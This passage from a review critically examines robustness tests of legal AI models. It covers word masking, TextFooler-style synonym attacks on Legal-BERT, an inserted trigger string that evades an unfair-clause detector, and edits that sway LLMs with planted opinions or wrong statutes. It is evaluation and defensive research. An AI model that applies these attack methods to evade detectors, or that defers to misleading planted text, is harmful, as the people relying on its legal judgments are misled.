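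The ECtHR percentages also don't show how many cases changed. The test set has 1,000 cases, so one prediction per case would give a multiple of 0.1%, but the 2022 version reports 99.78% for Legal-BERT when function words are masked. The researchers must therefore have counted several predictions per case, either by making several masked copies or by treating the ten human rights articles as separate decisions. If they made one copy of each case and counted the articles separately, a change in 0.2% of decisions would mean 20 changes out of 10,000, which could affect as many as 20 cases. If they averaged over many copies, an even larger share of cases could contain a single word or bracket that reverses the prediction when masked.

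On LEDGAR, masking a single word changed 11.3% of Legal-BERT's predictions, but some of these changes are not mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that words such as "vegetables" or "agriculture" reveal a provision's topic, and that even a person would struggle to classify the provision without them. Masking a word therefore doesn't reliably preserve the correct label. The changes after masking punctuation (3.2%) or articles (1.6%) are better evidence of a weakness, because neither normally reveals the topic.

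RoBERTa's 70.0% with auxiliaries masked is the lowest figure in the study, and it is hard to trust. The 2022 results are reported to two decimal places, yet RoBERTa's figure is exactly 70.00%, and Longformer and BigBird, another model for long documents, are both at exactly 90.00%. Such round numbers could come from as few as ten examples, and neither version of the study explains them.

The mask itself can also affect a classifier's predictions. Real contracts and judgments never contain the placeholder, and fine-tuning data normally doesn't either. El Kacemi and colleagues warn that masked text is unlike the inputs a model has learned to handle, so the model's probabilities may be unreliable. If a prediction changes when a placeholder replaces a comma, the cause might be the missing comma or the placeholder. Deleting the comma without replacing it would help to tell the two apart. Synonym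 attacks avoid the problem by substituting real words.

### Conflicts between the two versions

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that irrelevant changes altered at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments on the main ECtHR task, but the largest change in their results for that task is 0.34%. They also wrote that both of their new methods beat Legal-BERT on this task by at least 14 percentage points, which is impossible because Legal-BERT keeps more than 99% of its predictions. The 2024 version replaces the first claim with "at most 11.27%", which matches the LEDGAR result for masking any single word.

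The revision introduced a new error, however. The 2022 version claimed that CASAM kept over 99% of its predictions on the two human rights tasks, and the results support this. The 2024 version extends the claim to all three tasks, but on LEDGAR, CASAM kept between 89.7% and 99.2% of its predictions, exceeding 99% only when articles were masked.

Several individual results also changed. BigBird kept 81.6% of its LEDGAR predictions under single-word masking in the 2022 version and 96.4% in the 2024 version. All three of its 2024 figures for single-word masking match its figures for masked function words, which suggests a copying mistake. Legal-BERT's result for masked auxiliaries on LEDGAR fell from 98.5% to 96.8%, the same as its result for punctuation. The drop widened CASAM's apparent advantage from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

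Despite these discrepancies, both versions show high stability on ECtHR and lower stability on LEDGAR for all the BERT-type models except the long-document ones. However, the discrepancies make small differences between models unsafe to rely on.

### Do punctuation and function words decide cases?

The researchers also tried to identify the words that matter most to Legal-BERT, which they call evidence words. For each word *d<sub>i</sub>* in a text *D*, they masked that word to produce *D*′ and calculated

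*F<sub>y</sub>*(*d<sub>i</sub>*) = *o<sub>y</sub>*(*D*) − *o<sub>y</sub>*(*D*′),

where *o<sub>y</sub>* is the model's score for the correct label *y*. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.65 when "detention" disappears, for example, that word has a value of 0.15. They then kept only the top 5% of words in each ECtHR case. With these words alone, Legal-BERT retained 92.13% of its original performance. The most frequent evidence words included "the", "of", "to", full stops and commas, though "court" also made the list. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model bases its judgments on words with hardly any meaning.

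The researchers' data do not establish that Legal-BERT gives "the" special weight. "The" and the full stop are among the most frequent items in any English text, so they would also be among the most frequent in a random 5% of the words. The researchers observe that the evidence words and the training text have similar frequency distributions, which is roughly what random selection would produce. To support the claim, they would have to show that "the" is more common among the evidence words than in the cases as a whole.

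Another weakness of the 92.13% figure is that the formula uses the correct label to choose the words, so the selection favors words that push the model toward the right answer. Namazov and colleagues avoided this by using the label the model predicted, since nobody knows the correct label when a model is in real use. Their Legal-BERT classifier had an F1 score of 0.77 on full cases, 0.73 on fragments chosen by the model's attention weights, and 0.51 on random fragments, which is about chance level on their balanced dataset. Selected fragments can evidently carry most of the information the model needs, but that alone doesn't make them legally irrelevant.

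Results from heavily masked text are also hard to interpret. El Kacemi and colleagues ranked the tokens in ECtHR cases by a different method and masked all but the top 1%, 5% or 10%. Legal-BERT's predicted probabilities shifted by about 0.13 on average at all three levels. If the top-ranked words were driving the predictions, keeping ten times as many should have brought the probabilities noticeably closer to the originals. When a text is almost entirely placeholders, the model may produce much the same output whichever few words remain.

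Namazov and colleagues asked a legal expert to assess the passages that two extraction methods had identified as the basis for Legal-BERT's predictions in ten cases. In nine cases for one method and seven for the other, the expert found that the passages neither supported the outcome nor were enough to decide it. Many were fragments containing dates, paragraph numbers and broken clauses. This is consistent with the model using irrelevant cues, but the extraction methods may also have picked out the wrong passages. Automatic measures gave conflicting results on which method better reflected the model's behavior.

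In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, Belew (2025) applied another method to four BERT-type models on two US case-law tasks. Most tokens had almost no influence, whether they were function words or legal terms. One model has no commas, full stops or parentheses in its vocabulary and processes them as unknown symbols, yet it scored highest on the harder task, with an F1 of 0.687 compared with 0.620 for ordinary BERT. Good performance on that task therefore does not require punctuation, although models that receive it might still use it.

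The paragraph-number experiment by T.Y.S.S and colleagues is stronger evidence that models rely on irrelevant cues than any list of evidence words, because they identified a specific cue, explained how it got into the data, removed it and measured how much performance fell. Chen and colleagues found that Legal-BERT kept 99.8% of its predictions on court-found violations after they deleted a number. The two results do not conflict, because Chen and colleagues used the later LexGLUE dataset, which leaves out the rejected complaints that had made the numbers informative.

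### Changing the model's attention

To reduce the influence of *N*, the researchers altered the step in which a model combines information from different words. In each layer, BERT calculates an attention score for every pair of tokens, which governs how much one token contributes to the other's new numbers. CASAM, short for causality-aware self-attention mechanism, changes these scores before the model uses them:

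*S*′ = *αS* + (1 − *α*)*S* ⊙ *A*.

Here *S* is the table of original scores and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. *A* contains a 1 for each pair of words that language software has linked and a 0 for every other pair. The software extracts statements of who did what, such as "she was entitled to special allowances", and identifies "she" as "the first applicant". Linked pairs keep their scores, while the scores of unlinked pairs are multiplied by *α*, a setting between 0 and 1.

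The model then applies the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score and scales the weights to add up to one. Suppose a word has scores for only three others, and *α* is 0.25:

| Other word | Linked? | Original score and weight | New score and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "detained" | Yes | 1 (27%) | 1 (55%) |
| "the" | No | 2 (72%) | 0.5 (33%) |
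| Comma | No | −2 (1%) | −0.5 (12%) |

"Detained" gains weight at the expense of "the", as intended. But the comma also gains weight, because shrinking a negative score moves it up toward zero. Even with *α* at 0, the two unlinked words would together keep 42% of the weight, so the formula as written can weaken the influence of *N* but does not block it. Both versions also recommend a higher *α* when the software is more accurate. This seems backwards, since *α* = 1 restores the original scores and removes the software's effect. Neither version gives the value of *α* that the researchers used.

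The software also identifies grammatical links, not legal relevance. "Bob was 47 years old" is a statement about a person, so it could pass the filter even though Bob's age belongs to *N* in the researchers' own example.

CASAM's gains were modest. On ECtHR violations, it raised Legal-BERT's micro-F1 from 72.3 to 73.8 and its macro-F1 from 66.0 to 68.5. These are gains of 1.5 and 2.5 points, but the text of both versions of the paper gives 3.8% and 4.5% for the same comparison. On LEDGAR, the share of predictions that changed fell from 5.2% to 3.8% when function words were masked and from 3.2% to 1.9% when punctuation was masked. The ECtHR predictions had almost no room to improve on this measure.

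Neither version reports repeated training runs, which matters for gains of this size. El Kacemi and colleagues trained Legal-BERT on ECtHR cases with and without an unrelated adjustment, using five random starting points. The adjustment raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in one run but lowered it by up to 2.8 in the other four, for an average loss of 1.4.

Results for CIESAM, a second method in the 2022 version, cast further doubt on the causal explanation. CIESAM mixes each original text with a condensed version built from the linked phrases, so that *N* makes up less of the input. F1 scores rose by about as much as with CASAM, but on LEDGAR, CIESAM was less stable than unmodified Legal-BERT when auxiliaries (92.6% against 98.5%), articles (95.9% against 98.4%) or punctuation (95.7% against 96.8%) were masked. A model that had learned to ignore these words and punctuation marks should have become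 more stable.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues used a simple model to list words that predicted the outcome, then had a lawyer with expertise on the court mark the ones with no legal bearing. They trained the classifier so that a second network could not easily use the classifier's internal numbers to recover those words, the country involved or the length of the text. They then compared the paragraphs that most influenced the classifier with those that experts had marked as relevant in 50 cases. For violations found by the court, the overlap rose from 40.1% to 46.0%, compared with 36.7% for random selection. Micro-F1 fell by about one point.

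## Searching for synonyms that change a prediction

When Chen and colleagues masked words by fixed rules, Legal-BERT kept almost all its predictions on human rights cases. Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, instead searched for the words that most affected a model's prediction and tried replacements until the prediction changed. They tested four fine-tuned classifiers this way. Legal-BERT's accuracy on human rights cases fell from 83.42% to 36.27%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

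### How the search works

The method closely follows TextFooler, an attack on general text classifiers introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). The attacker needs only the scores the model gives each label, not access to its parameters.

The search begins by deleting each word in turn to see how much the model depends on it. As in Chen and colleagues' search for evidence words, a word's importance is normally the fall in the model's score for the correct label. Let *M<sub>y</sub>*(*X*) be that score for label *y* on text *X*, and let *X*∖*w* be the text without the word *w*. If the deletion switches the prediction to another label *y*′, the search also adds the rise in the score for *y*′:

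*I*(*w*) = [*M<sub>y</sub>*(*X*) − *M<sub>y</sub>*(*X*∖*w*)] + [*M<sub>y′</sub>*(*X*∖*w*) − *M<sub>y′</sub>*(*X*)].

For example, the model might correctly predict a human rights violation, with a score of 0.70, from the invented sentence "The police held the applicant without charge".

| Deleted word | "Violation" | "No violation" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| "held" | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.22 + 0.22 = 0.44 |
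| "charge" | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| "without" | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| "police" | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The search starts with "held" and looks for replacements using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Ordinary embeddings give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, so opposites such as "guilty" and "innocent" are often close together. Raj and Devi used "counter-fitted" embeddings, which other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart.

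Suppose the nearest words to "held" include "kept" and "hosted". With "kept", the model still predicts a violation, so the search rejects it. With "hosted", the prediction changes to no violation. A second program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then converts the original and edited texts into lists of numbers and compares them. The search discards the edit if their similarity is below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. If the similarity here is 0.85, the edit passes and the search succeeds. But "The police hosted the applicant without charge" means that the police gave the applicant free hospitality, so the new prediction is arguably correct.

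The procedure printed in Raj and Devi's paper drops any replacement that doesn't change the label, even if it lowers the model's score, so it can change a prediction only when a single replacement is enough. TextFooler usually combines several. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reports that TextFooler changed about 9 of the 39 words in an average news item. Raj and Devi built their software on a standard attack library, so it may also have combined replacements. They do not report how many words they considered or changed per case, or how many synonyms they tried for each word.

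### Results on cases from three courts

On the ECHR dataset, the model predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found any violation. On SCOTUS, it sorts US Supreme Court decisions into 14 subject areas, such as civil rights and criminal procedure. On ILDC, it predicts whether the Supreme Court of India accepted at least one of the petitions in a case. Raj and Devi fed the models 1,000 adversarial examples, the texts that the search produces. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, with the performance drop ratio in parentheses.

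| Model | ECHR | SCOTUS | ILDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.21% → 33.12% (59%) | 68.33% → 36.42% (47%) | 67.24% → 22.59% (66%) |
| Legal-BERT | 83.42% → 36.27% (57%) | 76.47% → 41.67% (46%) | 63.37% → 25.26% (60%) |
| RoBERTa | 79.27% → 36.05% (55%) | 71.69% → 41.91% (42%) | 71.26% → 38.92% (45%) |
| Hierarchical model | 81.03% → 39.18% (52%) | 78.02% → 43.19% (45%) | 74.89% → 37.21% (50%) |

Legal pretraining seems to help a little. Under attack, Legal-BERT scored 3 to 5 points higher than BERT on each dataset. But RoBERTa, which learned from a larger collection of general text, did about as well as Legal-BERT on ECHR and SCOTUS and scored almost 14 points higher on ILDC. Raj and Devi attribute Legal-BERT's weakness on ILDC to the lack of Indian documents in its pretraining. This explanation is plausible because Legal-BERT also had the lowest ILDC score before the attack.

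BERT, Legal-BERT and RoBERTa process only the last 512 tokens of each case. The average case has 1,619 words in ECHR, 3,208 in ILDC and 5,853 in SCOTUS, so these models process less than a tenth of the average SCOTUS case. The hierarchical model processes the whole text in overlapping chunks of 510 tokens. RoBERTa encodes each chunk, and a smaller network combines the results.

Comparing the hierarchical model with RoBERTa therefore gives a rough idea of what reading the whole document adds. On unedited cases, the hierarchical model was 2 to 6 points more accurate. Under attack, it was 3 points ahead on ECHR and 1 point ahead on SCOTUS, but 2 points behind on ILDC. Raj and Devi write that its accuracy fell least, but this is true only on ECHR. A longer text may contain more evidence to outweigh one misleading word, but it also gives the attacker more words to try.

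Small differences between scores in the table may be due to chance. With 1,000 examples, a score of 36% has a margin of error of about 3 points. A figure such as 36.27% can't come from a single run on 1,000 texts. Raj and Devi may have averaged several runs, but they don't mention doing so.

### Are the replacements synonyms?

The attack is a fair test only if the edits leave the correct answer unchanged. Raj and Devi rely on the similarity threshold to ensure this and report no check by lawyers or other readers. A threshold of 0.5 is very loose. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news items with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher. Replacing words with their opposites gave about the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms. These results came from comparing only a short stretch of text around each edit, and similarity was even higher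 when Chiang and Lee compared whole texts. Raj and Devi's printed procedure compares whole texts, which are thousands of words long, so the threshold probably rejected almost nothing.

The word embeddings are also an unreliable safeguard. For each attacked word, Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings and looked them up in WordNet, a database that groups synonyms by sense. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, one was a synonym in a different sense (as "hosted" is for "held"), one or two were other forms of the same word, and the other 27 were none of these. WordNet is a strict standard, because a word that it doesn't list as a synonym can still fit a particular sentence. The embeddings did keep out opposites.

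In general English, far fewer synonym attacks succeed when the edits must pass stricter checks on meaning and grammar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of reviews. The average rating was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to "not sure". They used human judgments to set stricter thresholds, 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, or "agree". Across five datasets, the success rate of attacks against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word threshold mattered most, since 53–87% of attacks succeeded without it.

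Raj and Devi did not repeat their attack with stricter thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy would remain. Even a threshold of 0.98 tests only similarity in ordinary meaning, and "cancel" and "terminate" could easily pass it.

The two edits that Raj and Devi print, both from ILDC, are not clean synonyms. One changes "failed to tell" to "faulted to tell", which is ungrammatical, though a reader can guess the meaning. The other changes "the statement of the appellant" to "the statements of the appellant", which is often harmless, but not if the court has to decide whether the appellant gave one account or several. The source text is also damaged. The sentence with "failed" begins "He companyld number possibly have", evidently a garbled "He could not possibly have". If the same fault affects other cases, the models learned from text in which "not" often appears as "number".

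Very small edits can still change a prediction. With the stricter thresholds, Morris and colleagues found a film review whose predicted sentiment changed from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films".

### Training on attacked texts

Raj and Devi also tried to make the models more robust through adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked texts as well as the originals. They first trained each model on unedited cases for three passes through the data. In each of seven further passes, they attacked the current model, added the resulting texts to the training set with their original labels, and trained on both. The model's parameters, θ, are adjusted to minimize

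*L*<sub>nat</sub>(θ) + γ*L*<sub>adv</sub>(θ).

*L*<sub>nat</sub> is the loss on the original texts, and *L*<sub>adv</sub> is the loss on the attacked ones. The loss for each text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so a lower probability gives a larger loss. γ controls how much the attacked texts count, but Raj and Devi don't give its value.

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on the original text and 0.3 on the attacked one. The losses are 0.22 and 1.20. Raising the first probability to 0.9 would reduce the loss by only 0.12, while raising the second to 0.6 would reduce it by 0.69. If γ is 1, training therefore concentrates on the attacked text.

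For comparison, the researchers tried back-translation, which paraphrases each text by translating it into French and back into English. These paraphrases do not target the model's weaknesses. The table shows accuracy under attack after each kind of training.

| Model and training | ECHR | SCOTUS | ILDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT, ordinary | 36.27% | 41.67% | 25.26% |
| Legal-BERT, back-translation | 39.36% | 43.15% | 41.66% |
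| Legal-BERT, adversarial | 64.07% | 52.71% | 51.96% |
| Hierarchical, ordinary | 39.18% | 43.19% | 37.21% |
| Hierarchical, back-translation | 46.10% | 45.02% | 42.03% |
| Hierarchical, adversarial | 69.32% | 61.53% | 58.29% |

Adversarial training was far more effective than back-translation in most of these tests, and it changed accuracy on unedited text only slightly. Legal-BERT's accuracy on unedited cases fell by 1.4 points on ECHR and 2.4 on ILDC, and rose by 0.6 on SCOTUS.

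A score of 64% on ECHR is still poor. *BayesJudge* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) reports 65.8% accuracy on a similar ECHR task for a model that apparently gave every case the same answer.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Raj and Devi write that they fed the retrained models 1,000 adversarial examples "as earlier", but it is unclear whether they generated new examples against each retrained model or reused the old ones. If they reused them, the test was too easy. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020), word replacements found by attacking RoBERTa were much less effective against other models. Morris and colleagues did attack their models again after adding adversarial examples to the training data, and found no significant gain in robustness. They generated those examples only once, while Raj and Devi made new ones in every pass,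 so both results could be right.

Adversarial training also depends on edits that preserve meaning. Each attacked text keeps its original label, so if "hosted" replaces "held", the model learns to predict a violation from a sentence about hospitality. Enough such examples could make the model ignore changes that should affect the answer.

### Why masking and searching give such different results

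A model's performance can collapse under attack even if its predictions barely change in a masking test, because the test estimates how often a typical edit changes the prediction, while an attack needs to find only one edit that does.

Suppose an attacker can try 400 different replacements in a case, and each has a 0.2% chance of changing the prediction. A tester who makes one replacement at random will measure an invariance rate of 99.8%. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 400 works is

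1 − (1 − 0.002)<sup>400</sup> ≈ 55%.

In practice, the chances that different replacements will change a prediction are not independent. A borderline case may have dozens of replacements that work and a clear case none, which would make the search succeed less often than if the chances were independent. Combining several replacements in one text would make it succeed more often. Evidence from general English supports the basic explanation. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* found that random word replacements had little effect, but a search for replacements worked well against the model it targeted.

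The two legal studies differ in more than their use of search, however. Chen and colleagues asked models which of ten human rights articles a state had breached. Raj and Devi asked only whether there was a violation, apparently using the older dataset in which T.Y.S.S and colleagues found that paragraph numbers revealed the outcome. Masking removes a word without adding another, whereas a bad synonym can introduce a false fact. To isolate the effect of searching, a tester would have to run the same model twice on the same cases with the same list of replacements, choosing replacements at random the first time and by search the second.

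A worst-case result also depends on how long the attacker can search. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) argues that almost no model stays accurate against an attacker who can query it many times, so researchers should fix the limits on the attack before they compare defenses. In one of Morris and colleagues' tests on film reviews, a thorough search succeeded 12.0% of the time, using an average of 4,432 queries per text, while a quick search succeeded 10.6% of the time, using an average of 27. Raj and Devi do not report how many queries they made.

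### Other tests of legal classifiers

Azam and colleagues tested classifiers that decided whether a sentence from a judgment overruled an earlier decision. They paraphrased the test sentences in simpler English, without searching for weaknesses in the models. Accuracy on the paraphrases was 82.5% for BERT, 85.6% for Legal-BERT and 68.3% for Legal-RoBERTa. The researchers report that scores fell across the models, so legal pretraining didn't guarantee robustness here either. Legal-RoBERTa recognized only 39% of the overruling sentences, but 96% of those it labeled as overruling had that label in the dataset.

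The paraphrases may have caused some of these misses by changing the legal meaning of the text. In one example, a court "disapproved" another court's decisions in the original but "disagreed" with them in the paraphrase. A higher court that disapproves a decision normally deprives it of authority, but any court can disagree with a decision it has no power to overrule.

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, trained Legal-BERT to flag unfair clauses in the terms of service of online platforms. A company might want to get such clauses past a detector, which gives it a motive to search for weaknesses. The researchers searched for a short string of words to insert into each clause, and the string they found lowered the model's score on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. The string made little sense in context, so the result is more relevant to deliberate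 evasion than to ordinary redrafting. Nineteen people then tried to spot altered sentences, but the researchers didn't ask them whether the legal effect had changed.

*Kalt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used legal knowledge to choose the edits. It used keywords typical of each criminal charge to attack a Chinese BERT model that identified charges. In one example, replacing "knife" and "death" with rarer synonyms changed the prediction from intentional homicide to intentional injury. This is a clear mistake, since a reader still understands that the victim died. In another, replacing a verb meaning "steal" with one meaning "rob" changed the prediction from larceny to robbery. A lawyer might well agree with the new prediction, because the edit changed the fact that separates the two crimes.

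None of these studies reports that lawyers checked whether the edited texts were legally equivalent to the originals. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), which tests LLMs on altered contracts, sets legal criteria for judging edits, but they concern whether an edit creates a strong contradiction. Evaluators must answer "no" if the change is cosmetic or if establishing the contradiction would take an expert legal opinion. An edit they reject as a contradiction could therefore still change the parties' rights.

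## Changes to the facts and statutes given to large language models

Automatic synonym attacks often change the facts of a case by accident. To avoid this in *J&H*, Hu and colleagues had legal experts prepare material for the edits. They gave LLMs the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked which of four easily confused charges was correct. They then replaced words in the facts, added a sentence or supplied a statute, and measured how far accuracy fell.

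Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, the Chinese models Baichuan2 and ChatGLM3, a version of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned in Chinese, and Farui, a legal model from Alibaba Cloud. All five date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading models. The results below come from 3,323 questions based on LEVEN cases. They report similar results for 15,806 questions based on CAIL2018.

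### From everyday synonyms to a judge's opinion

Some of the edits use the four elements that Chinese judges look for in a crime: who acted, in what state of mind, what they did, and which protected interest they harmed. In the conveyor-belt case, for example, the person who acted is a factory worker and the protected interest is public safety. The table shows the range of performance drop ratios across the five models. The "similar charge" is always one of the three wrong answers.

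| Edit to the case facts | Performance drop ratio |
|---|---|
| Replace a random word with an everyday synonym | −1.3% to 0.2% |
| Replace words for the four elements with everyday synonyms | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Replace words for the four elements with legal synonyms | 5.4% to 9.7% |
| Add "It was a fine day." | −1.9% to 0.5% |
| Add "It's a dark night, a perfect time for murder." | 0.5% to 5.3% |
| Add the elements of a similar charge, taken from case facts | 3.0% to 17.5% |
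| Add the elements of a similar charge, taken from the statute | 11.2% to 36.7% |
| Add that the defendant had committed the similar crime before | 1.6% to 36.4% |
| Add that a pupil thought the similar charge was right | 8.5% to 37.7% |
| Add that a judge thought the similar charge was right | 19.3% to 44.2% |

Replacing a random word with an everyday synonym made almost no difference. The largest change was a gain of 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Legal synonyms had a clearer effect, lowering GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67.1% to 62.3%. A judge's opinion lowered accuracy much more, from 84.9% to 55.5% for Farui.

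The sentence about a fine day is a control because it lengthens the facts without bearing on any charge. It left accuracy almost unchanged, so the larger drops must come from the content of the other added sentences. Longer distractions may have more effect. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) placed legal questions between two blocks of filler that contained no instructions, legal terms or numbers, to imitate people without lawyers who include irrelevant details. It reports effects like those found in research on general tasks, but it also removed all the line breaks, so the filler may not be the only cause.

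Hu and colleagues conclude that remarks about the outcome are the most effective kind of edit. That is true of four of the models, but Baichuan2 lost more from the statutory elements of a similar charge (31.3%) than from anyone's remark about the outcome (21.5% at most). Their list of edits also swaps the sentences for the labels "judge" and "lawyer", probably by mistake. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the losses for "lawyer" range from 21.3% to 42.9%.

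Hu and colleagues found that the opinions did the most damage at the beginning and end of the prompt and the least in the middle. A tester who tries only one position could therefore misjudge how easily such opinions sway a model.

### Which of these edits are legally irrelevant?

A drop in accuracy is a sign of weakness in a model only if the original charge is still correct after the edit. The edits involving everyday synonyms and the weather easily meet that condition, but they lowered accuracy only slightly. The more damaging edits need closer checking to see whether they meet it too.

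The experts compiled a dictionary of legal synonyms, but Hu and colleagues do not report that anyone checked each edited case. Some replacements may have changed a fact that separates two charges, as with the swap of "steal" for "rob" in *Kalt*. Part of the 5–10% drop may therefore come from models that responded correctly to the changed facts.

The added elements are harder to defend as irrelevant because they appear at the end of the facts, where a reader would take them as part of the case. If the original facts describe a careless worker and the added text describes someone who set a fire on purpose, the facts conflict and arson becomes an arguable answer. This edit tests how a model handles conflicting facts more than how well it ignores irrelevant text.

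Hu and colleagues say that earlier crimes do not affect the current judgment under Chinese criminal law. That is reasonable if the task is only to choose the charge, although a criminal record can affect the sentence and some offenses depend on repeated conduct. Four of the models lost less than 8% of their accuracy from this edit, while Llama 3 lost 36.4%.

A model that is unsure which charge applies is not clearly wrong to give some weight to a judge's opinion. A law student torn between two charges would learn something from hearing which one a judge preferred, and the prompt does not warn the model that every opinion in the test is wrong. Still, a judge's opinion is not evidence of what the defendant did, and a court should reach its own view of the facts.

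A pupil's opinion is better evidence of suggestibility than a judge's because a pupil has no expertise to defer to. The pupil's opinion lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 37.7%, not much less than the judge's did (44.2%). For Baichuan2, the figures were 8.5% and 19.3%, so more than half of the judge's effect could be deference to expertise. These drops in accuracy don't show whether the models switched to the charge named in the opinion or to another wrong one.

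### Supplying the wrong law

Hu and colleagues also added a statute after the answer options, with a note that the model could refer to it. Every model was more accurate when given the statute for the correct charge and less accurate when given the statute for a similar charge.

| Model | No statute | Correct statute | Wrong statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 84.0% | 72.8% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 83.4% | 65.2% |
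| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 79.8% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 47.1% |
| Farui | 84.9% | 88.8% | 82.4% |

Giving the models the wrong statute is a fair test, because a lawyer would compare this real law with the facts and see that it doesn't fit. But the improvement with the correct statute does not prove that the models made that comparison. A model that favored whichever charge had its statute in the prompt would also improve with the correct statute and get worse with the wrong one. Supplying the statutes for all four charges would remove the hint that a single statute gives.

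Newer models also have trouble with misleading legal text. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union legislation affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. They supplied the relevant documents and then altered details such as effective dates, exceptions or the ranking of two provisions. The models, which included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, tended to rely on the altered text even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

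These edits change what the supplied law provides, not just its wording. The researchers count an answer as correct if it matches the real law, and their prompt allowed models to disregard misleading material. But a model can detect a false effective date only if it already knows the right one. Lawyers often supply a statute because a model's knowledge may be out of date, and they want the model to follow the supplied text. The result is therefore more a warning about unreliable sources than evidence that models misread statutes.

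### Legal training and changes to the prompt

Hu and colleagues conclude that legal models are more robust than general ones, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of legal training. It includes only one legal model, Farui, which also differs from the others in its design and general training. Farui was the most accurate model before any edit and lost the least accuracy from legal synonyms and from the wrong statute. But it lost 34.6% of its accuracy after a judge's opinion, more than any model except Llama 3, and it lost more than GPT-3.5 when the edit added a previous crime or the elements of a similar charge.

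The researchers then tried three ways to make the models more robust. They supplied the statute closest to the facts, asked for step-by-step reasoning about the four elements, or gave two example cases, one for the correct charge and one for a similar charge. They report results for four models, and only for the edits that add elements. The table shows the performance drop ratio when the added elements came from the statute.

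| Model | No help | Statute | Step by step | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 31.3% | 15.8% | 33.4% | 3.2% |
| ChatGLM3 | 12.3% | 5.4% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3 | 36.7% | 12.6% | 33.7% | 33.1% |
| Farui | 12.1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 27.3% |

Giving the models the closest statute helped three of them substantially and Farui hardly at all. Examples nearly eliminated the drop for Baichuan2 and halved it for ChatGLM3 but more than doubled it for Farui, although Hu and colleagues write that examples did not improve robustness. The examples may also have made the questions easier, because a model that saw cases for only two of the four charges could rule out the others. The researchers report only ratios for these tests, not the underlying accuracies, so it is unclear how well the models performed with each kind of help.

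Step-by-step prompting made little difference, but the models may not have written out any reasoning if the basic prompt's instruction to return only the number of the answer stayed in place. The result is also weak evidence about current models trained to reason at length before answering.

### Typing errors and substituted words in law exams

Hu and colleagues used only Chinese cases. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) edited English and German law exam questions from the LEXam dataset. They gave 500 multiple-choice and 400 open questions in each language to Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, and a 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another Gemini model graded the open answers from 1 to 5.

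The researchers tested typing errors only on the newer model, by inserting random characters into the questions.

| Question type and language | Score before | Change after typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, English | 74% | None |
| Multiple choice, German | 51% | −4 points |
| Open, English | 4.14 out of 5 | −0.12 |
| Open, German | 3.62 out of 5 | −0.43 |

The typing errors affected Gemini 2.5 Flash little in English and somewhat more in German. The four-point drop in German is a performance drop ratio of about 8%, though some of it could be due to chance in a test of 500 questions. It is also unclear how badly the errors damaged the text, because the paper describes a 30% chance of an insertion at each character but elsewhere gives the rate as a share of tokens. Ioannou and colleagues call these edits "syntactic", although the edits corrupt the spelling without changing the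 sentence structure.

The other test replaced about 15% of the tokens with words that BERT predicted would fit the context. Scores fell for both models, especially on the open questions. The newer model held up fairly well on multiple choice, and both kept relatively strong scores on open questions in English. The paper shows these scores in charts and does not list the size of each drop.

A replacement word can suit its context and still change the meaning. Changing "The tenant paid the rent" to "The tenant owed the rent" leaves a natural sentence, but it would change the answer to most exam questions about the tenant. With roughly one token in seven replaced, many questions could contain at least one such change. Ioannou and colleagues do not report that lawyers checked the edited questions, so the drop could come from fragile models, altered questions or both. The typing errors are a cleaner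 test because a reader can usually tell what the original word was.

### Words and sentence structure

None of these legal studies changed sentence structure alone. Hu and colleagues replaced words and added sentences, while Ioannou and colleagues altered letters and words. Azam and colleagues rewrote judgments in simpler English for classifiers, and these paraphrases could change vocabulary and structure together.

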